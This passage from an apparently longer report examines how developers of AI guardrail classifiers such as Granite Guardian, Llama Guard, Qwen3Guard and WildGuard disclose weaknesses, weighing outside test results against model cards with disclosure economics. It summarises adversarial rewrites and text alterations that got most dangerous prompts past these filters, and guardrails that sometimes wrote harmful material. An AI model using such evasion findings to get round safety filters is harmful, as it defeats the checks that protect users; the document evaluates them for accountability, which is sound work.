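Bassani and Sanchez examined this problem more directly by rewriting a published attack while keeping its logic. Four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of dangerous prompts under the original attack but between 29% and 98% under the rewritten one. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the developers had trained the models on the original attack or something like it.

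The same four models had looked very strong against slight alterations to the text. When Bassani and Sanchez took the most damaging slight alteration for each prompt, the models missed no more than 5% of the dangerous prompts, whereas Llama Guard 3 8B's misses rose from 1% to 20%. But one kind of slight alteration also made the Granite Guardian models flag between 19% and 62% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1% to 3% without it. After a heavier alteration, all four flagged at least 92% of them. They had apparently learned to flag odd-looking text whether or not it was dangerous.

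The strongest attack got 81% to 100% of the dangerous prompts past each guardrail. The researchers warn against reading much into the better results, since they used only 100 dangerous prompts, all blatant and in English. Missing such obvious prompts is a serious weakness, and even a guardrail that catches them may miss subtler ones.

Kang and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Granite Guardian. They took unsafe examples that five leading guardrails had all flagged correctly and altered them to evade detection. On average, WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, let through 19.8% of the altered examples, while a Granite Guardian model with 5 billion parameters let through 92.8%, the worst result of the five. The two teams used different attacks and different versions of the tool, so both results can be right. But a buyer who read only one of the papers would have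 a badly skewed idea of how well Granite Guardian withstands attacks.

The results for Llama Guard 3 8B vary widely even when testers don't deliberately alter the prompts. It caught 99% of Bassani and Sanchez's dangerous prompts but 21.8% of the harmful prompts in Young's collection. Meta's own results imply a recall of about 65%. On Nvidia's copy of the Llama Guard 4 card, Meta reports 69% recall on its in-house English test, 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B.

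Much of the difference comes from what the tool had to detect in each test. About three quarters of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreaks from public collections. Qwen3Guard has a separate category for jailbreak attempts, but Llama Guard has categories only for kinds of harmful content, such as violent crime or hate. Meta had also promoted Llama Guard 3 8B as having "much lower false positive rates" than its predecessor, in a description carried on Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Young's results fit that description, since the model let through almost every harmless prompt, but it also let through most of the harmful ones.

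### Four releases side by side

The table below compares a statement about each of four tested releases with an outside result. The results come from Young for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, Kang and colleagues for Llama Guard 4, and Bassani and Sanchez for Granite Guardian.

| Release | Developer's statement | Outside result | Would it have warned a buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Performance "may degrade under sophisticated, targeted attacks" | The 8B model caught about a third of new harmful prompts and 90% of public ones | Partly: it gives no size, and the prompts did not target this model |
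| Llama Guard 4 | It "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks" | Without attacks, recall ran from 3.4% to 75.9% depending on the field | No, but the card's results table and list of categories would have helped |
| Granite Guardian | The training data included attacks | Slight alterations led to false alarms on up to 62% of harmless prompts | No |
| WildGuard | As a live filter, it cut successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4% | It missed 22% of harmful prompts | No, unless the buyer knew that 2.4% describes the whole system |

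The table illustrates the problem but can't show how often disclosures fall short, because outsiders chose these tools for being prominent and easy to obtain. Only the statements about Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 come from limitations sections. The other two are claims about training or performance, relayed by the testers, and show only whether a buyer who read them would have been prepared for the result. WildGuard's two figures also measure different things, since the 2.4% is for the whole system and the 22% is for the guardrail alone.

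The Qwen Team's warning appears in the technical report, after the conclusion, and begins "Like most other guardrail models". It is generic and slightly misleading. Young gave all ten guardrails the same prompts, some of them quite ordinary, but a buyer could reasonably infer from the warning that the danger comes from skilled attackers who study the tool. Qwen's card for the smallest model in the series has no limitations section, only links to the report and other pages. The download page showed about 1.3 million downloads in a month.

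A more useful warning, in a note under the results tables, is that the Qwen Team calculated its averages using whichever of the model's two modes did better on each test set. Strict mode treats "controversial" content as unsafe, while loose mode treats it as safe. On seven English sets of prompts, this gives the 8B model an average F1 of 90.0. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model, PolyGuard. There is a case for choosing the mode separately for each test set, because the sets use different definitions of harmful content. But an operator would have to know which mode suited its traffic before seeing the results.

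Llama Guard 4's limitations section is better than the quotation in the table suggests. Meta says that correct verdicts on defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, and it recommends more complex systems for products where these categories matter a lot. It also warns that it tested mostly with a few images at a time. A buyer can check these conditions against a planned product, although Meta gives no error rates for them.

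The 3.4% recall comes from text that breaks rules based on the European Union's data protection law, which is a hard test for a tool with a single broad privacy category. The card's list of 14 categories gave readers some reason to expect poor results there, but less reason to expect worse results than those of the earlier Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught 24.5% of the same examples. On rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, recall fell from 38.7% to 3.8% between the two versions.

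Meta writes that Llama Guard 4 "roughly matches or exceeds the overall performance" of Llama Guard 3, and F1 rose by 8 points in its in-house English test. Kang and colleagues' results partly support the claim, because recall rose in their other ten sets. But in the Qwen Team's tests, Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 than Llama Guard 3 8B on all seven English sets of prompts, averaging 75.9 against 79.4. Although the Qwen Team was promoting a competitor, it had no obvious reason to favour one of Meta's models over the other. Someone deciding whether to upgrade would have wanted to know about the Qwen Team's results, but Meta's card gives only the in-house ones.

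### Withheld, vague or undiscovered

When outsiders find a weakness that the developer did not clearly disclose, the developer may have withheld it, described it vaguely, or never discovered it. The result is much the same for the buyer, but only withholding and vagueness can be strategic.

Vagueness is the easiest to establish, because the developer's own tables may contain the proof. In the limitations section of the Llama Guard 4 model card, Meta writes that the model's multilingual abilities "might be limited" by its training data. The same card reports a recall of 43% across seven languages other than English. Meta therefore knew that the model missed more than half of the harmful content in its own test, but described the limitation as only a possibility.

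The Qwen Team did something similar with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which checks an answer word by word as the model writes it. In the report's limitations section, the team says that this version "may exhibit" higher error rates in languages with little training data. In the team's own multilingual test, the smallest streaming model had an average F1 of 64.4 on prompts, compared with 74.8 for the ordinary version of the same size. The team describes the average loss from streaming as "merely around two points" in the main text, which is fair for most of the results but not for this 10.4-point gap.

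Both companies published these numbers in their tables. Leaving them out of the limitations section harms readers who go straight to that section and assume it contains the worst of what the developer knows.

Withholding is much harder to prove, and none of the three tests provides a clear case. One possible case is the drop from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4 on public test sets. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) dates the release to 29 April 2025, and most of the seven sets that the Qwen Team used had been public since 2024 or earlier, so Meta could have run them with little effort. The published evidence doesn't show whether Meta ran them and disliked the results or never ran them, perhaps because other organisations' test sets can follow different safety policies. Meta gives a related reason on the card for leaving competitors' models out of its comparisons, saying that they are typically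 not aligned with the policy that Llama Guard 4 was trained on.

To show that a developer knew, an outsider would need something that ties the knowledge to a date:

- An internal test result from before the release would be the strongest evidence, especially with a message showing that the people who wrote the card had seen it. Outsiders rarely get this without a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator.
- A report from an outsider would show when the developer learned of a weakness. Young says that organisations using the tested models received the findings before publication, and Meta's card invites people to report vulnerabilities. A developer that receives such a report and later publishes an unchanged card has made a knowing omission.
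- Training data aimed at a particular weakness shows that the developer expected the problem. It doesn't show how much of the problem remained after training.
- A successor's card may give a poor score for the older model, as Meta's did for Prompt Guard. This proves that the developer eventually measured the weakness, but not that it had done so when the older model came out.

Some weaknesses were probably unknown to everyone. Young found that two guardrails sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. In a few cases the guardrail wrote the harmful material it was supposed to block. A developer that tests its tool by counting "safe" and "unsafe" labels could easily overlook this, because such an answer may look like any other missing verdict. The percentages are approximate because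 Young identified the answers with an automatic search for long, conversational text and checked only some of them by hand.

An outsider can also blame a developer for a weakness that comes from the test or from somebody else's changes. Young ran five of the guardrails with seven sets of instructions, and the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the set. The lowest score in Young's main results, a recall of 4.5%, came from a community version of Llama Guard that Meta did not release. Meta had no duty to describe that version's faults and may never have tested it.

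A gap between what a developer disclosed and what outsiders found is weak evidence of strategic framing, because no team can test everything and even a candid developer will probably miss something serious. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders would find an undisclosed weakness in 90% of guardrails from candid developers and 95% of those from strategic ones. Finding one would multiply the odds that the developer was strategic by 0.95 / 0.90, or only about 1.06. An internal result that predates the card but was left out of it would raise the odds far more, because candid developers would seldom omit one.

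Developers could make their silence easier to interpret by listing what they did not test. The safety card that Chae and colleagues proposed in August 2026 has a section for "Known Limitations & Evaluation Gaps". There, a developer can tick a box to state, for example, that it did not systematically test safety across languages, and can describe gaps in the test data and limits on time or money. Ticking the box would warn buyers, and the statement would be exposed as false if internal results for those languages later came to light. However, because the box refers only to systematic testing, a developer could run a few informal tests, see poor results and still truthfully tick it.

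## Why a developer admits a weakness or stays silent

A developer that leaves a weakness off its model card risks buyers assuming the worst about anything missing. Economists have worked out when this risk should lead sellers to disclose everything and when it shouldn't. They assume that sellers care only about the price they get, so they can predict how much disclosure a buyer could expect without any goodwill from the seller.

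### Why silence should unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and cannot label it falsely. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have put seven on the label and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

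The argument also works step by step in a market where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every seller is silent, buyers value each product at the average, which is 50. Sellers above 50 then gain by disclosing their quality. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too, and the value of silence falls to 12.5. Four more rounds bring it below 1. In general, if everyone below some quality T is silent, buyers value silence at T/2. The process can stop only when the best silent seller has nothing to gain by disclosing:

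T = T/2, and therefore T = 0

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist whose customers will never buy from it again, and found that even this seller can't mislead rational buyers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a similar proof for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them.

The result depends on four premises:

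- Disclosure is free.
- Buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses. Anyone can count the oranges in a box, but as Grossman points out, nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't detailed enough.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information. In Milgrom's model, they can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
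- Buyers draw the inference, and assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out.

If all four premises held for guardrails, a law against false statements would be enough to make developers publish complete model cards. Some guardrail results do meet the second premise, because anyone with the weights can check a stated recall figure on a public test set. A generic limitation, though modest, has the same defect as the doctor's boast.

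Grossman also suggests that when quality is hard to describe, a seller can offer a warranty against some visible failure instead, and buyers will be suspicious of anything less than a full one. Downloadable AI models seldom carry a warranty. Of the 500 popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied, 286 used the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which disclaim all warranties. The lack of a warranty is little reason to distrust those models, because Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product. A guardrail's failures also depend on the operator's traffic, policy and threshold, so few developers could sensibly insure against them.

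### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version of the model. A seller of quality T who discloses gets T minus the cost, c. A silent seller gets T/2, the average of everyone below T. The seller on the borderline is indifferent:

T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c

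If disclosure costs 10, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers value a silent seller's product at 10. A seller of quality 15 would net only 5 by disclosing, so it does better by staying silent, even though buyers interpret silence correctly. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no seller gains by disclosing.

A guardrail developer needs few resources to run a test and add a line to the card. The larger risks are indirect, because a rival can quote the admitted figure in its own comparison table, a customer can use it in a complaint, and an attacker might learn from it. Smith gives examples of the same kind of concern, including companies that redact details from contracts they have to file with the US financial regulator and managers who refuse to give amounts or locations on calls with investors.

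*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's, that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure because withholding it does the company more harm. By that logic, a developer would find it easier to stay silent about a bad result from 50 prompts than about one from 50,000.

### When the seller may have nothing to disclose

Managers sometimes withhold information that would cost nothing to release, such as a forecast of annual earnings. Dye (1985) tried to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In the resulting model, a seller may not have the information and can't convincingly prove that they lack it, so when a seller stays silent, buyers can't tell whether the seller is uninformed or hiding a bad result.

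Suppose a seller has evidence of its quality only half the time. Uninformed sellers have to be silent, and their average quality is 50. Informed sellers are silent if their quality is below T, which is true of T/100 of them, and they average T/2. The value of silence is the average over both groups:

value of silence = (½ × 50 + ½ × T/100 × T/2) / (½ + ½ × T/100)

The borderline seller is again indifferent, so this value equals T. Multiplying out gives:

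T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and therefore T = 100 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4

Informed sellers below about 41 therefore hide among the uninformed ones. The same calculation with other chances of having evidence gives these results:

| Chance that a seller has evidence | Informed sellers are silent below | Share of silent sellers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |
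| 100% | 0 | – |

If buyers have even a little doubt about whether a seller has evidence of its product's quality, many sellers with bad products can stay silent. For example, if only one seller in a hundred lacks evidence, informed sellers whose products are in the bottom 9% can keep quiet. But as more sellers have evidence, a silent one is more likely to be hiding something.

Buyers of guardrails can roughly judge an omission by how easily the developer could have run the missing test. If a model card leaves out a well-known public test set that takes minutes to run, the developer probably has a result it didn't publish. It may well have no result to report for a language that lacks a public test set. Buyers will have to guess these probabilities, because nobody outside the company knows which tests it ran.

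The model probably understates the problem. In it, chance determines whether a seller has evidence, whereas a guardrail developer chooses what to test. A developer that expects a poor result in some language can skip the test, then truthfully say it has no evidence of a weakness there.

### Five good results out of how many?

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that every unreported item is no better than the worst reported one. The buyer is not fooled, because he knows how many items there are in total.

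Readers of a model card usually don't know how many tests the developer ran. Suppose a developer runs a guardrail on 20 test sets, with recall scattered evenly between 50% and 100%, and prints the best five results. On average, the printed scores will have a mean of 93% and a minimum of 88%. A reader who thinks there were only five tests will believe the guardrail's average recall is 93%. A reader who knows about the other 15 can infer that their scores lie between 50% and 88%, estimate their average at 69%, and get the correct overall average of 75%.

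Another developer might run five tests on a better tool, average 93% and publish everything. The two cards would look alike. The number of tests a developer ran is worth disclosing even without the results, because it lets readers discount the results they do see. Guardrail buyers normally can't verify the amount of data, a case Milgrom left for later work.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

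The remaining premise is that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested it with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to the receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If the theory were right, receivers would treat silence as a 1, and senders with any higher number would reveal it.

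Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, so staying silent was a sensible response to their trust.

Slightly too much trust from receivers can keep senders silent. Suppose senders hide only 1s and 2s, which are equally common. The best estimate after silence is then 1.5. If receivers guess 2 instead, a sender with a 1 benefits from staying silent and a sender with a 2 gains nothing by revealing it, so neither has a reason to change.

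Players in a repeated game can learn from feedback what silence usually meant, but guardrail buyers get little feedback. An operator may choose a guardrail only once every year or two, and a missed attack often leaves no obvious trace. On the other hand, the engineers who choose guardrails may know more about how developers write model cards than laboratory players know about a game that is new to them. No experiment in this line of work has used model cards, so it is unknown how much engineers discount an omission.

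### When an admission pays

These models of voluntary disclosure explain why managers withhold bad news better than why they share it. Smith notes that managers volunteer bad news more often than the models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, fear lawsuits if they delay, or expect the news to help them in the market for their products. Research on persuasion points to some less obvious benefits of admitting a weakness.

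A developer may admit a weakness to gain credibility. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, *Two-sided Advertising*, pooled earlier experiments and found that two-sided messages, which include something unfavourable about a product along with the favourable claims, make the advertiser more credible. The usual explanation is that readers don't expect a seller to mention a flaw, so they attribute the admission to honesty and become more willing to believe the rest.

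An advertiser who understands this will admit a flaw that loses few sales or, better still, one that comes with a strength, as when a restaurant says its food takes a while because the kitchen cooks everything to order. The two limitations that OpenAI lists for gpt-oss-safeguard are a little like this, because they result from its flexibility, but that doesn't show that OpenAI chose them for effect. Most research on two-sided messages also concerns advertising, and engineers comparing technical documents may be less easily persuaded.

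Revealing bad news before an opponent can, which psychologists call stealing thunder, has a similar effect. In experiments with mock jurors, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) found that a damaging fact did less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams (2003) later found that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors about the tactic. A guardrail developer would gain most from disclosing a weakness that outsiders had already reported privately or were likely to find soon, and nothing from disclosing one that would otherwise stay hidden.

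Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Only some of those who gained from high estimates had to disclose this.

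On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough, and their own estimates were higher than when nothing was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned.

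The parallel with guardrails is loose. The advisers disclosed their incentives, whereas a limitation statement is about the product, and nobody seems to have tested whether writing one leads developers to make bolder claims elsewhere. It plausibly could, because a team that has written "not immune to adaptive attacks" near the end of a card may worry less about writing "outperforms" at the top. Readers should therefore not treat a limitations section as a reason to trust the headline claim.

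### Protection from liability

A company that has warned customers about a problem is usually in a better legal position than one that kept quiet. This gives developers a reason to issue broad warnings, because their lawyers can't predict which failure will lead to a claim. Publishing figures is riskier, because a developer that says its tool misses 57% of harmful text in certain languages warns customers but also proves that it knew about the problem.

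A legislature can make specific warnings safer for a company than vague ones. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies' forecasts if they come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have often held that boilerplate doesn't qualify. That law covers statements to investors, not model cards.

*Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that even companies with a legal duty to disclose still weigh the benefits of silence against the penalty for getting caught. Under a rule requiring a limitations section, a developer would likewise weigh the harm from an embarrassing admission against the chance that anybody could prove it had left something out.

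Some evidence suggests that lawyers don't write most model cards. Many developers publish an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms behind a link that users may never have noticed. A developer keen on legal protection would therefore at least mention its policy on the card, but only 106 of the 500 cards in their study did so. Many of the other models may have had no such policy, which would also suggest that lawyers weren't closely involved.

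### What each motive would lead a developer to admit

The motives lead to different kinds of admission, so the contents of a limitations section are some evidence of why the developer wrote it.

| Motive | Weakness a developer would admit | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buyers assuming something worse | One that they already suspect, if the truth is milder | With a figure |
| Gain credibility | A minor one, or one that comes with a selling point | Plain, followed by the selling point or a workaround |
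| Get in before a critic | One that outsiders have found or soon will | In the developer's own terms, preferably with a fix |
| Feel free to make bold claims | Almost any, since the act of admitting is what counts | Short and generic |
| Reduce liability | Every foreseeable one | Broad, with "may" and few figures |
| Help users choose | One that would change a user's decision, even if nobody else could find it | A condition and a size |

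Developers can make the same admission for different reasons. A clear warning about slow running speed would fit the credibility row and the last row equally well. The most telling admissions are specific, damaging and about weaknesses outsiders could not have found themselves, because a self-interested developer has little to gain from such admissions. For example, HiveTraceLab reported that its guardrail wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless replies in a reserved test set. Because the set was private, the company could have left the result out with little risk of discovery.

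Admitting a weakness doesn't prove that a developer is candid in general. A developer that wants a reputation for being forthcoming has a selfish reason to publish an occasional unfavourable result. This hardly matters to a buyer, as long as the reputation is valuable enough that the developer keeps publishing such results.

### Innocent reasons for a short list

Developers with no wish to mislead could produce many of the same omissions. They may not know about a weakness, because they ran out of time or never thought of the right test. They may also lack space, since a card that listed every result would be hard to use, and Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to be a page or two long. A team then has to choose which results to include, and if it believes in its product, it may sincerely regard the good ones as representative.

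Habit also affects what developers disclose. Chae and colleagues used software to compare the wording of the 500 cards and found that many resembled others from the same developer. If a company uses much the same text for every model, a missing limitation may reflect only its template. The template could still be strategic, since somebody chose it, but the omission wouldn't show that the company was hiding a result for this particular model.

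Professional norms can encourage a developer to disclose a weakness or to stay silent about it. A researcher used to conference papers may write a limitations section because every paper has one, and fill it with conventional remarks about scope. Someone trained in computer security would be more likely to state which attacks the tool isn't designed to stop.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

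Some developers stay silent for a more serious reason. Attackers can target a published weakness, and the developer may not be able to fix it quickly. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss a similar worry about AI models that companies use internally. They accept that disclosing details of safeguards could help adversaries evade those safeguards, and that other details could help competitors.

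Security experts have argued about secrecy for well over a century. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained the whole system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) review the debate since then in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* and ask what it means for AI. They concede that of two equally well-built systems, the one with a hidden design may be harder to attack, because an attacker first has to work out how it functions.

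They object to relying on secrecy. An attacker may find the flaw even if nobody publishes it, and in the meantime users have a false sense of security. Publication also brings in more people to look for problems and lets other designers avoid the same mistake. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

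Kerckhoffs's principle applies poorly to guardrails. A cipher can stay secure after its design is published because its security depends on a key that the user can keep secret and change. A guardrail has no such key, and its weaknesses are in its weights. Outside tests suggest that every current guardrail has serious weaknesses. A developer can't simply build one that stays safe when attackers know everything about it, so secrecy is more useful here than in cryptography.

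Fixing a guardrail is slower than fixing ordinary software. The developer has to retrain the model, and people who have downloaded the old version may keep using it for years. A published weakness can therefore stay exploitable for a long time, but these users can't protect themselves unless somebody tells them about it.

How well secrecy protects a guardrail depends on how the guardrail is released. If the weights are downloadable, an attacker can privately test thousands of texts in minutes and see how the scores change, so leaving a weakness off the model card hides very little. If the guardrail is available only through an interface, the developer can limit queries and look for suspicious patterns, so secrecy delays attackers longer.

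Whether a developer admits a weakness also depends on what it would have to publish. Operators need to know when the tool fails and how often, but they rarely need the altered texts that got through. Publishing a recall of 43% across seven languages probably gives an attacker no better a hint than a few minutes of testing would, while publishing a working attack saves the attacker far more effort. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and the public later, once there has been time for a fix. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose publishing summaries and sharing sensitive details with trusted outsiders.

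Hall and colleagues want AI developers to do more than list known failures. In security engineering, a system's specification normally includes a threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand and those it doesn't cover. They would like AI developers to describe the uncovered part so completely that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether it is in scope, though they admit this is a distant goal. A guardrail developer could start by naming the kinds of attack, languages and text lengths it had in mind.

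Some weaknesses are almost useless to attackers. A guardrail that wrongly flags a third of harmless medical questions annoys patients and costs the operator money, but it doesn't help anyone get harmful text through. Neither does slow processing, nor a missing verdict on ordinary text if the operator blocks any text without a verdict. Fear of helping attackers can't explain why a developer doesn't disclose these weaknesses.

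### Telling strategic framing from honest brevity

The direction of the omissions is the most useful thing to look at. A developer that is merely short of space should drop good results as well as bad ones. Suppose an outsider learns that a developer ran 20 tests, half of which made its guardrail look good, and published four. If the developer had chosen without regard to the results, the chance that all four would be good ones is:

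10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 = 4.3%

This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the choice may have an innocent reason. The four test sets might be the best known, for example, and also the easiest. An outsider should check whether the same rule would have excluded any of the good results.

Lack of space explains leaving a weakness out better than it explains describing one vaguely. Mistral AI used 12 words to write that Shieldstral's reliability varies across languages and domains with uneven training data. "F1 is 70.3 on one multilingual test, where a rival scores 86.1" is also 12 words. When a developer has a figure but uses the same amount of room for a generic statement, brevity can't be the reason. The reason could still be habit, so it helps to check whether the developer is equally vague about its strengths. If the model card reports strengths to one decimal place and describes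 weaknesses only with adjectives, the vagueness looks much more like framing than habit.

The timing of a developer's admissions over several releases can help show why it makes them. An honest developer will sometimes be the first to report a weakness in its own tool, while the tool is still current. If a developer only admits weaknesses after outsiders have published them or a new version has fixed them, it is probably responding to pressure. One late admission means little, since the developer may have learned of the problem from the outsiders.

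Comparing successive model cards can show whether a company reports the same tests out of habit or selects them by their results. A company that uses a fixed template will keep the same tests in its next card whether the scores rise or fall. If tests disappear mainly when scores have fallen, the company is looking at the results before deciding what to print. Meta's second card for Prompt Guard is a mixed case because Meta dropped both its most flattering test results and its least flattering one.

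Outsiders can test a developer's claim that it stays silent to protect users from attackers. If the claim is true, the developer should still publish its false positive rates and be willing to show the sensitive results to someone it trusts. Charnock and colleagues observe that private sharing can deal with most of the risks of disclosure but can't fully remove the risk to a company's reputation, because regulators or other outsiders may dislike what they see. A developer that refuses even a confidential reader is therefore more likely to be worried about its reputation than about attackers, unless it has reason to fear a leak.

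A buyer can also ask the developer in writing, "Have you measured recall in Swahili, and what was it?" The developer then can't cite limited space as a reason for leaving the figure out. Asking also removes much of the doubt about whether the seller has the information, which is what lets sellers hide in Dye's model. A developer that omitted the figure for brevity can supply it, and one that never ran the test can say so, though an internal record may later contradict that claim if it is false. A refusal is harder to interpret because many companies refuse such requests as a matter of policy, but it is more informative than a blank on a model card if the company readily answers questions about its strengths.

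## Measuring how complete a disclosure is

A buyer who asks a developer about Swahili learns about one possible omission. Judging a whole model card takes a broader measure, disclosure completeness, which is the share of the weaknesses known to a developer that its published documents state:

disclosure completeness = weaknesses stated / weaknesses known

The numerator is fairly easy to count, but it should include only specific limitations. A generic limitation such as "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks" arguably covers every attack anyone has tried, so a developer could score 100% with one sentence.

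The denominator is the real difficulty, because the evaluator has to count things that the developer didn't publish. There are three candidates.

| Denominator | What the fraction measures | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the developer planned | Whether it published the results it promised | Anyone, if the plan is public |
| Failures the developer recorded | Whether it told readers what it knew | People with access to its internal records |
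| All failures that exist | How much readers learn about the tool's weaknesses | Nobody exactly, but outsiders can estimate it |

The definition above uses the second denominator, which is the best guide to a developer's candour but makes careful developers look worse. Suppose two developers release identical guardrails, each with 30 types of failure. One tests thoroughly, records 12 types and names 3 of them on its card, scoring 25%. The other barely tests, records only those same 3 and names them all, scoring 100%. Readers of either card learn of 10% of the failure types. Publishing only scores based on the second denominator would give developers a reason not to look for problems, so the third is worth estimating too.

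### Fixing the tests in advance

The first denominator requires a public plan. COMPare could calculate such a fraction for clinical trials because their planned outcomes were on record. Guardrail developers could make the same check possible through preregistration, which means posting a dated plan in a public archive before running the tests. The plan would fix at least four things:

- **Datasets.** The developer names every test set, with its version and languages, and discloses any source it shares with the training data.
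- **Operating point.** This is either a threshold or a rule for choosing one, such as the threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1% on a named set of harmless prompts.
- **Attack budget.** The developer states how many attempts the testers get at each harmful text, how long they have, and whether they can see the guardrail's scores.
- **Success criterion.** The developer defines a miss, including how to score a missing verdict or one like Qwen3Guard's "controversial", and states what recall it would regard as a failure.

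A developer sometimes has to change its plan, for example after discovering that a test set is full of wrongly labelled texts. It should then post a dated addendum that gives the old plan, the new plan and the reason, and says whether anyone had already seen results. The final report should list every change and, where possible, also give the result under the original plan.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for a neighbouring field, psychology-style experiments on AI models. Researchers commit to exact model versions, the full text of their prompts and rules for discarding unusable responses. If they plan to try several models or wordings, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They can also register branching plans, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot test exceeds 90%.

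To show how much freedom researchers otherwise have, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

Some economists doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can easily run many and report one. That is a good answer, but low cost also makes preregistration easier to cheat. A guardrail developer could run 50 tests in private, then register the 10 that went well. The template asks for a history of pilot tests and a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun, but a dishonest developer could lie about both. Preregistration is much stronger evidence when the developer can't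 obtain the test data beforehand, such as when an outside body holds it.

### A preregistered safety study

Preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which was itself preregistered. The study tested whether a model's safety scores change when the model works inside a scaffold, meaning software that gives it tools, adds a critic or splits its task into parts. Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical analysis before analysing 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks.

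The plan set a margin of two percentage points, within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. Two of the three scaffolds fell within it. The third, which splits up the task, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Without a registered margin, a reader might wonder whether Gringras had chosen two points after seeing the results. Gringras also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and reports that only one held up.

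Gringras's study is a good reason to fix the success criterion in particular. It used an AI judge to decide whether models had refused a request. Scoring refusals by keywords instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

The paper lists nine departures from the plan. Four are marked as resolved because the final version follows the plan after all. The other five include a sixth model, a different statistical method, and a configuration error that limited the length of some answers. The largest change came separately, in an addendum. Gringras realised that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) actually tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras replaced them with a proper sycophancy test and kept the original questions in the paper as a comparison.

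A second registered experiment departed further from its plan. The plan called for new test questions, but all 600 that Gringras used also appear in the main study, and the paper omits the registered statistical tests. Gringras discloses both facts, so readers know to treat the results as descriptive.

### What the reporting standards would reveal

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting AI tests. None was designed for guardrails, though the ideas apply to them too. Most of these forms help developers better describe the results they choose to publish, but do little to reveal results they leave out.

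The standard that goes furthest is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero. One of them requires developers to report results under alternative test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or to state that they ran no such tests. To hide a bad result and still earn the point, a developer would have to make a false statement.

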